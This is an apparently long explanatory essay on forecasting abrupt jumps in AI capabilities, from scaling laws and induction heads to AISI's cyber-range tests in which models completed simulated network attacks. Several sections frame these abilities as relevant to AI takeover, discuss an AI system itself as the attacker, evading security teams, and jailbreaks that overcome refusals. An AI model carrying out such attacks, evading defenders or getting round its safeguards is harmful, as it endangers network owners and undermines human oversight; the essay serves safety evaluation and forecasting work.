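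A simple case is α = 1, where the second skill matters a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and so on. If a missing skill adds 1 to the loss wherever it is needed, the numbers are:

| Skills learned | Average loss still to be removed | Part of it that the next skill removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.058 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 | 0.1% |

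Learning ten times as many skills cuts the remaining loss roughly tenfold, and the loss curve looks smoother as training continues. But each new skill still produces a complete jump in performance on the predictions that need it.

Michaud and colleagues reproduced this with small networks and a data set of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to tell whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks appeared far more often than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss across subtasks followed a power law.

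The results for language models were less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of several Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that predicting these tokens depends on many quanta, much as a person's height depends on many genes. But they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete, and concede that a smooth process might explain gradual improvement more simply. They also had only one seed per model size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that the theory usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps.

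Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a much larger scale in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, with more than 110 training runs of models from 290 million to 6 billion parameters. They tracked the loss on individual tokens in context. Each token's loss typically stayed on a plateau, fell within a limited stretch of training, then settled on a lower plateau. More of these drops came early in training than late, and the distribution of their times was close to a power law. The researchers reconstructed the slope of the overall loss curve from this distribution and the average shape of a drop. They also used the distribution to choose training text, which made the loss fall 11% faster.

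Wang and colleagues found that the loss on the same token dropped at nearly the same time in runs with different seeds, whereas Baherwani and colleagues found widely varying times. Wang and colleagues studied tokens in ordinary text, while Baherwani and colleagues studied prompts that need a particular attention pattern. Wang and colleagues also used mostly larger models, and learning became more reliable with size in both seed experiments. It is unknown which result better describes the abilities of today's largest models.

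### The jump that was large enough to see

Researchers had already seen one of these jumps on an ordinary loss curve. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, studied 34 transformers during training. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared, the head raises the probability of "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that records, for each token, the token just before it.

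Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, as the difference between the loss on the 50th token and the 500th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and then hardly changed. Induction heads formed during the same period. The overall loss curve had a visible bump at that point, because repeated text is so common that the new skill affected a large part of the data. The change also made some predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, models got better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

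Models with one layer, which cannot combine two heads in this way, never showed the jump. When the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer was enough, those models showed it too. Removing induction heads from small models destroyed most of their in-context learning. For large models, the evidence that these heads account for most in-context learning was only correlational, and some of the large models had only 15 checkpoints.

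*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports that part of the mechanism forms before the ability. In three model families, the head that attends to the previous token appeared first. In OLMo-1, another open model, this head was in place after 8 billion tokens, but the copying ability did not reach the researchers' threshold until 12 billion. The timing was less random than in the experiments of Baherwani and colleagues, as five sets of Pythia checkpoints all made the jump by 2.1 billion tokens. Their timing could still have differed by up to about 1 billion tokens, because the previous checkpoint was at about 1.1 billion. The ability could also fade, as in the smallest of these models, where the score for induction heads later fell from 0.93 to 0.36.

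### Searching for hidden breakthroughs

Most jumps would be far too small to make a bump in the loss curve, and researchers who don't know what to test for will miss them. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for these jumps without choosing the skills in advance in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. Training moves a model through a space with millions of dimensions, one for each parameter. Their method, POLCA, splits this movement into directions and estimates how much the movement along each direction changed the loss on each example. It then groups examples whose loss changed at the same time along the same direction, on the assumption that they rely on the same new skill.

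POLCA was first tested on a 9-million-parameter model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated them by digit position, but not by whether they involved a carry. In the best of those groups, only 51% of the examples involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group. More than a third of the POLCA groups showed a jump after the average loss had leveled off, while none of the ordinary groups did. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, POLCA found groups that matched points of grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

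But a jump along one direction does not necessarily mean the model suddenly gained a new ability. The ordinary loss on the same examples was often smooth, so someone testing the model's answers might still have seen gradual improvement. The method also needs very frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation. Kangaslahti and colleagues have used it only on small models.

### Narrow tasks and broad abilities

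The models in the Baherwani experiments were at least 400 times smaller than GPT-3, and copying a string is much simpler than breaking into a network. Baherwani and colleagues consider it an open question whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

Even at small scale, models learn some things gradually. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that models' internal representations of numbers improved smoothly from the start of language training. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) found that small transformers learned their first skills in sharp steps, but that later skills, which seemed to build on copying, appeared together and more gradually. A sudden change in behavior can also follow gradual internal change. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models slowly developed useful internal features while still performing poorly, then suddenly mastered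 the task.

The quantization model itself predicts that broad abilities will often improve gradually. If a task draws on many skills that models learn at widely separated times, each new skill improves the result a little. On a broad exam such as MMLU, for example, a language model that learns some law gets more answers right even if it still can't answer the chemistry questions. A jump is more likely if the task depends on one skill, or on several that models learn at about the same time.

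This averaging works only if each part helps on its own. Copying a string required two kinds of head, each of little use without the other. A takeover-relevant ability might resemble the exam if a model could work around a missing skill. If every skill were essential, the ability would appear only when the model learned the last one, even if it had learned the others gradually.

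## Forecasting jumps, from GPT-4's coding score to today

A developer who can predict an abrupt rise in a model's abilities can prepare for it, even if the rise takes only weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known attempt to predict a model's abilities before its training ends.

### GPT-4's loss and coding score

OpenAI first forecast GPT-4's loss on some of the company's own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data. It fitted this equation to smaller models:

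L(C) = aC^b + c

This is the scaling law given earlier, with slightly different letters. C is the training computation, and c is the part of the loss that always remains. The smaller models each used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results, and it was very accurate.

The second forecast was about a skill. HumanEval is a set of problems that ask a model to write short Python functions. Using models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's computation, OpenAI found an approximate relation:

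−average of ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, and α and k are positive constants. As in the p^L model of arithmetic, success depends exponentially on a quantity that shrinks smoothly. Suppose a small model passes a certain problem 1% of the time, and each tenfold increase in computation cuts −ln(pass rate) by 40%:

| Computation relative to the final model | −ln(pass rate) | Pass rate |
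|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 1/100 | 2.8 | 6% |
| 1/10 | 1.7 | 19% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 37% |

The pass rate rises by more at each step, which makes it hard to extrapolate by eye. The values in the middle column shrink by the same proportion each time, so a forecaster can extend them.

OpenAI registered its predictions of GPT-4's HumanEval performance before training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

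The relation only works for pass rates above zero, so OpenAI fitted it only to problems that every model had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The relation therefore predicted how fast an existing ability would improve, not when a new one would appear. The 15 problems OpenAI set aside are more interesting for safety.

OpenAI also reported a trend that would have misled a forecaster. In the "hindsight neglect" task, models judge whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Models had done worse at this as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI concluded that some abilities remain hard to predict and planned to register more forecasts before future training runs.

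### Counting very rare successes

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, looked for progress in models that seem unable to do a task. Their method, PassUntil, runs a model on a problem until it has succeeded once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and this rate rose steadily with model size.

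Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and predicted the largest model's results from the others:

| Test | Actual success rate | Predicted with one curve for the whole test | Predicted with a curve for each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
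| Naming films from emoji | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

Separate curves worked better on three of the four tests, because success rates on easy problems level off while those on hard problems are still near zero. But the forecasts extended only from 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the largest model used for fitting, to 2.4 billion. Because the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, the larger model needed only about 2.6 times as much computation. Every success rate was also below 7%, so the test didn't cover the steep middle of the success curve.

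In the earlier worked example, where log-odds rise by 0.5 a month, every tenfold increase in attempts adds 4.6 months of warning. Ten attempts will probably include a success once the true rate is about 10%, four or five months before it reaches 50%. With 100,000 attempts, a success is likely once the rate is about 0.001%, 23 months before it reaches 50%. Making that many attempts is affordable for short programming problems that software can check, but would cost $10 million for a long task at $100 per attempt.

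Rare successes can also give a misleading trend. Eight further tasks required models to pick up an unusual rule from examples in the prompt. On five of them, performance improved faster and faster as models grew, and the standard formula did not fit. Hu and colleagues call this pattern accelerated emergence. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

Hu and colleagues proved that having many steps in a task doesn't explain the speedup. If every step follows the standard formula, progress on the whole task slows over time because the hardest step eventually limits it. Extrapolating from small models then predicts success too early, which is the safer mistake. Progress speeds up if a model contains several mechanisms that can each solve the task, and a faster-improving one takes over. In that case, extrapolation predicts success too late. A formula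 with two such mechanisms fitted the data better, but Hu and colleagues describe their check of this explanation as superficial.

### Revealing an ability before it appears

PassUntil does not work on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide small gains. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took another approach. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. They found that fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at an earlier stage than models that see only a few examples in a prompt, and that more fine-tuning data moves this point earlier still. Their forecast runs this effect in reverse:

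1. Take several checkpoints of a model that still performs at about chance level.
2. Fine-tune copies of them on different amounts of task data.
3. For each amount of data, D, estimate the training loss E at which performance starts to rise.
4. Fit the curve E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C, where k, α and C are constants, and extend it down to the few examples that an ordinary prompt contains.

Snell and colleagues applied this to checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open model, with 3 billion parameters. They predicted where the versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters would begin to improve. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. They then left out the later checkpoints to find out how early the method still worked:

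| Benchmark | Computation at the start of the rise, relative to the largest model needed for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school math) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

If developers quadrupled training computation every year, these leads would range from just under six months to just over a year. Snell and colleagues point out that these leads fall far short of OpenAI's factor of 1,000, though OpenAI was predicting abilities that smaller models already had. They also compared formulas on the same four benchmarks, so the method may do somewhat worse on a new task.

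Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest model in Meta's LLaMA 2 family, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. The method predicted that improvement would begin at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion), but no such model existed to test the prediction. They caution that fine-tuning may work less well for agents that must combine many skills. Many takeover-relevant tasks require such combinations.

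In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues suggested forecasting performance on multiple-choice tests by tracking the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers as well as right ones. A forecaster would fit a separate curve to the probability of every option on every question. The model should start to answer a question correctly when the curve for the right option passes all the others. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as computation increases, which gives forecasters some trend to fit. But among cases where the right option had the same probability, the probability of wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude. They left the forecasting itself to future work, so the method has no measured lead time.

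A developer can also look for warning signs during a single training run. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* tested this on small transformers, using an internal mechanism known to form before a particular ability. Across 80 runs, the ability took about 1.19 times as long to appear as the mechanism, so a mechanism that formed on day 50 would signal an ability on about day 60. The prediction intervals contained the true time in 39 of 40 cases, and the method raised no false alarms in 33 runs designed to provoke them. A simpler version that tracked only the mechanism failed in all ten runs where the mechanism was useful for something else. The method requires knowing in advance which mechanism to look for, and it has not been shown to work on frontier models.

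### How often the fits fail

These methods depend on performance following a regular curve, which it often does not. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier project. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly enough for a simple formula to predict task scores from training loss. The other 61% included tasks whose scores jumped suddenly after a flat stretch, but also tasks whose scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated or showed no trend.

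Schaeffer and colleagues note that the earlier project found clearer trends in averages over dozens of tasks. The same data can therefore support a good forecast of the average but poor forecasts of most individual tasks.

Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers run their tests. CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean curve in one project but rose and fell in another, which used a different number of answer options. Scores on BoolQ, a reading test, showed no trend among models with similar losses but did show one across a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues think better techniques may fix some of these failures. Until then, they advise researchers to check that a curve holds in their own setting before relying on it.

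Research from 2026 gives no more reason for optimism about exact forecasts. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it. It also reports that the link between loss and ability described earlier holds across model designs, as long as the training data stay the same. That condition is hard to meet when forecasting a new generation of models, because developers usually change the data. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) instead estimates an upper boundary, the performance that the best models reach with a given amount of computation. This boundary may be more useful for a safety decision than a forecast of the typical model's performance.

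### Forecasts by people

Human forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress in recent years. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the length of the longest software task that any model would complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best result at the time was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 by year's end. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

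By March, Cotra (2026) considered this much too conservative and guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. A model released about two and a half months after the previous record holder had reached an estimated 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test was close to saturation. Cotra gave more weight to a simple count. Of the 19 tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

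Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd had been more optimistic about AI progress than most, but was often still too slow:

| What was forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard math problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
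| Length of software task completed 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| AI solving a major open math problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public made the largest errors. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

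Todd gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, those gains are about 0.7 and 0.8, while going from 10% to 12% is a gain of only 0.2.

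The best FrontierMath score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by the following September, a gain of about 3.2 units of log-odds, or 0.35 a month. That is slower than in the worked example. Steady progress could have produced the whole rise, but a forecaster who thought in percentage points would still have missed it.

Not every forecast was too low. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario co-written by Lifland and Kokotajlo, predicted very rapid AI progress. Their follow-up, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed, which they later revised to about 75%. According to Todd, most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

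### Testing intervals and safety margins

If forecasts are unreliable, a developer needs a safety margin, which means acting while the measured ability is still well below the dangerous level. The ability will keep growing until the next test, and then while the developer prepares safeguards. In log-odds, the level at which to act is

trigger = dangerous level − monthly progress × (months between tests + months to respond)

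Suppose the dangerous level is a 50% success rate, log-odds rise by 0.5 a month, and safeguards take three months to prepare:

| Time between tests | Success rate at which to act | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12% | 24 |
| 3 months | 5% | 62 |
| 6 months | 1.1% | 270 |
| 12 months | 0.06% | 5,400 |

Testing once a year instead of every three months requires almost 90 times as many attempts. AISI normally made ten attempts per task, which would allow only about two months for the interval between tests and the response combined.

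The margin must be larger if occasional success is already dangerous. If a 5% success rate is dangerous and tests run every three months, the developer has to act at 0.26%, a rate that takes about 1,100 attempts to detect. The margin must also allow for faster progress. If the pace doubled just after a quarterly test found a 5% success rate, the rate six months later would be 95% instead of 50%. Choosing a pace halfway between an old trend and a new one, as Todd did, would leave too small a margin if the new trend continued.

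Even a good test may underestimate a model's dangerous capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability, and that the worst behavior testers find is only a lower bound on what a model might do. Testing a fine-tuned copy of the model could help. In experiments by Snell and colleagues, fine-tuned copies showed abilities earlier than the ordinary model, so testing such a copy for dangerous capabilities would provide some safety margin.

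OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires safeguards for "Critical" models during development, so the company has to recognize a Critical ability while it is still building the model, and a test just before release would be too late. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how much decisions about safeguards can rely on test results as an open question.

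## Simulated network attacks, where success went from none to all

AISI tests whether AI models can break into computer networks by placing them in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to plan an attack and carry out every stage without human help. On two of these ranges, success rates rose from zero to 60% and 100% within months in 2026, while other measures of the models' ability rose much less.

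Simpler cyber tests cover one skill at a time. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model exploits a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time. A whole attack is a chained task, which succeeds only if every step succeeds, so a model can be good at single challenges and still never complete a whole attack.

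### Steps completed and attacks completed

The Last Ones is a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens. These were the two best models in April 2026:

| Model | Average steps completed | Attacks completed |
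|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |

Both columns come from the same twenty runs. Mythos Preview averaged 38% more steps than Opus 4.6, but it could also complete an attack, which Opus 4.6 had never done.

A month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. According to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

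These completion rates depend on the token budget as well as the model. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at the 100-million-token limit and expects larger budgets to improve results. Opus 4.6 might have finished some attacks with more tokens, so part of its disadvantage could be that it worked more slowly.

### Were all 32 steps equally hard?

The p^L formula from the dispute over arithmetic offers a simple model of these results. Suppose that every step has the same chance p of success and that a run ends at the first failure. A run then completes the attack with probability p³², and the average number of steps completed is

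p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p)

The value of p that matches each model's average can be used to predict the rest of its results:

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed | 16 | 22 |
| Chance of success per step (p) | 95.3% | 97.6% |
| Predicted completion rate | 22% | 46% |
| Actual completions | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Predicted average for unfinished runs | 12 steps | 13 steps |
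| Actual average for unfinished runs | 16 steps | About 18 steps |

The last figure follows from the others. Ten runs averaging 22 steps make 220 steps in total. The three finished runs account for 96 of these, which leaves 124 for the other seven.

In this model, halving the failure rate per step doubles the completion rate. An improvement of that size would not be surprising. The security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer software vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

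But the fit is poor in two respects. Opus 4.6 should have finished about two of its ten runs but finished none. The unfinished runs of both models also got further than predicted. Both suggest that most steps were easy for these models and a few were hard.

An extreme version of that idea fits better. Suppose that the 17th step is hard and all the others are certain to succeed. A model that never gets past it completes 16 steps every time. A model that gets past it in three runs out of ten finishes those three and averages 20.8 steps, close to the 22 that AISI observed. The completion rate would then depend on a single skill, and the newer checkpoint would only have needed to succeed at that step twice as often. On the real range, more than one step can surely fail. The token limit may also explain part of the pattern, because runs that advance at a similar pace will use up their tokens at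 a similar step.

Ten runs are too few to settle this. If the true completion rate of Opus 4.6 were 22%, all ten runs would still fail about 9% of the time. The difference between the models could also be luck. If they were equally good and three of their twenty runs succeeded, all three would come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The increase from three completions to six is even weaker evidence, because two equally good versions would show a gap at least that large in the newer one's favor about 18% of the time. The higher average and the success on Cooling Tower make a real improvement likely, but its size is uncertain.

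### Zero Energy

By April, the AI Security Institute (AISI) expected that ranges without defenses would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models. It built harder ones, and published results from the hardest, Zero Energy, on December 1, 2026. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted way in. The aim, according to AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), is to test whether a model can find and use an attack path that the designers did not intend.

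AISI tested three OpenAI models. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Designing, building and securing the range had taken five months, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

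The successes are firmer evidence than those on The Last Ones. If GPT-6 Astra's true success rate were below 76%, it would solve all 11 runs less than 5% of the time. Sol's result is harder to interpret. AISI usually makes ten attempts, and by the same standard, ten failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. A model also scores zero whether it fails at the first obstacle or just before the end.

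### A difference of four index points

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Sol scored 162 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. At the pace of recent years, a four-point gain takes about three and a half months. A gain of that size gives no reason to expect a change from complete failure to complete success.

We can estimate how much four points should matter from the slopes of Epoch AI's benchmarks. On ARC-AGI, a steep benchmark, scores rise from 20% to 80% over about 13 points, so four points add about 0.85 to the log-odds of success. If Zero Energy were equally steep and Sol's true success rate were 26%, the highest plausible figure after ten failures, GPT-6 Astra's would be about 45%.

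Success rates can rise more steeply on a chained task. If the attack consists of many equally hard steps, and the log-odds of success at each step rise by 0.85, the failure rate per step falls by a little more than half. That would raise Sol's success rate from 26% to about 56%. A model with a true success rate of 56% would succeed in all 11 of 11 runs less than once in 500 tries. So even with generous assumptions, four points of general progress and a long chain of steps do not explain the result, and something more specific to cyberattacks must have improved.

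A single index number can hide such an improvement. The security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the same two models on narrower cyber tasks, which it calls atomic challenges:

| Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Irregular describes these differences as fairly small, because both models were already strong on many individual tasks. But the difference in the second row could matter a great deal for a whole attack, because small failure rates add up over many steps, as they did with ten-digit answers.

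The table also shows a problem with using component skills as a warning. Going from 85% to 99% is a gain of 2.9 units of log-odds, as much as going from 19% to 81%, but on a chart it looks like a curve leveling off. At 100%, the test is saturated. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra also scores 100% on ExploitBench, another cybersecurity benchmark. Predicting success on long attacks from component skills requires tests hard enough to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 0.1% failure rate.

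### Whether cyber ability itself sped up

AISI also tracks a broader trend, the time horizon of models on cyber tasks. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded this faster trend by a wide margin.

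Exactly how far they exceeded it is uncertain, because both models had saturated AISI's tasks. It was also unclear in May whether they marked a new trend or a one-off jump. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing.

Nobody can say whether Zero Energy fits that trend. GPT-6 Astra was released in September, five months after AISI's report on The Last Ones. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, models should have become able to handle tasks about twice as long in that period. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but, as Thesis9 notes, cannot quantify the difference. The old trend continued if the range is twice as hard, but progress was much faster if it is ten times as hard.

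The strongest sign of a new ability is that the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. Such research might solve a problem that no amount of skill with known methods would, so it could have been the missing step. But AISI's earlier ranges all had a planted weakness, so models may have had little need for original research there. The behavior could have been developing for some time before a test required it.

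The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the range's design, called the result a step change in its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Critics have questioned such descriptions before. Epoch AI reports that they accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's abilities. Some pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on various cyber benchmarks, and that no cyber catastrophe followed its release.

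The objection confuses Anthropic's lead with the field's progress. If GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview, Anthropic had no unusual lead, but the field may still have advanced quickly. AISI found both models well above its trend. The absence of a catastrophe is evidence about how much harm a given level of ability causes in practice, which also depends on who has access to the models and how well people defend their networks.

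### Steady progress seen through a pass-fail test

The same results could also mean that OpenAI's models improved at a steady pace and the test made the improvement look sudden. The times and costs support this reading. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded on every attempt at Zero Energy, so their success rates show no progress between them, but GPT-6.2 Astra needed about a third of the time and 40% of the money.

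If Sol were as far behind GPT-6 Astra as GPT-6 Astra is behind GPT-6.2 Astra, a typical solution would take Sol about 118 hours and cost about $1,100. If evaluators stopped each run after 80 hours, most of Sol's runs would count as failures, and the three models would appear to go from little or no success to complete success. On a chart of the same models, hours per solution would fall steadily from 118 to 43 to 15. Thesis9 reports that AISI acknowledges Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

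The spacing of releases adds to the effect. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 never finished, and the two versions of Mythos Preview that AISI tested finished three and then six times out of ten. Had AISI tested only Opus 4.6 and the newer version, it would have seen a jump from none to six. On Zero Energy, AISI has no result from any model between Sol and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could have tested checkpoints of GPT-6 Astra during training, and if some had solved the range in a third or half of their runs, it would have seen the change as it happened.

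This reading explains why the change looked so complete, but it probably does not explain the whole change. AISI's time horizons, which are not pass-fail results from a single range, also rose faster than expected. The comparison with the index suggests that cyber skills improved faster than general ability. Most likely, cyber ability grew quickly between July and September on a task where a moderate gain in competence makes a large difference to the outcome, and nobody outside OpenAI could observe the models in between.

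Partial credit gave some warning on The Last Ones, where Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, half of an attack it had never finished. But the average could also have missed progress. If one hard step was the obstacle, the average would have stayed near 16 while models' chance of passing that step rose from 0.1% to 1%. Evaluators could detect such an improvement by starting many runs just before the hard step and counting how often the model gets past it.

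### Missing defenders

The Zero Energy results show what the models can do in favorable conditions. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, which normally make a model refuse to help with hacking. Members of the public would first have to get around these safeguards, for example with a jailbreak, a prompt written to overcome a model's refusals. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests for hacking, compared with 59% for Sol.

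Refusals make it harder for people to misuse a model. They matter less in a takeover, where the AI system itself would be the attacker, so tests without safeguards are a better guide to what it could do.

A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but Thesis9 reports that AISI considers them to have effectively started as attackers with a foothold in the network. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the models could break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. The error may have made the range easier for all three models, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between them if they had the same access.

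Zero Energy's largest omission was a security team. It had automated controls, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave a model fewer possible ways in but also less to search through.

On a real network, a model would have to avoid detection throughout the attack. Evasion is the one skill on which Irregular found almost no improvement, with 51% for Sol and 52% for GPT-6 Astra. If a successful attack also required one evasion step with a 52% chance, even an otherwise perfect model would succeed only about half the time. The threshold for reliably attacking a defended network could therefore be well above the one the Astra models have passed.

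Retries also help an attacker less if a defender can detect them. The first Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones 30% of the time, so ten independent attempts would include at least one success 97% of the time. But AISI did not penalize models for setting off alarms. If a defender noticed the first failed attempt and closed off the network, the attacker's chance of success would stay at 30%.

Some of these conditions may have caused the test to understate the models' ability, and AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". The models had no internet access during the test, and a longer or better-designed setup might have improved their results.

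### From "High" to "Critical" in one release

OpenAI rated Sol as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework and GPT-6 Astra as "Critical", the top level. The framework rates a model as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

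AISI thinks its results support the rating of both Astra models, mainly because of the second criterion. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible if Irregular's hardest targets were better protected than Zero Energy. They also show how much a threshold depends on the meaning of "hardened", which has no agreed measure.

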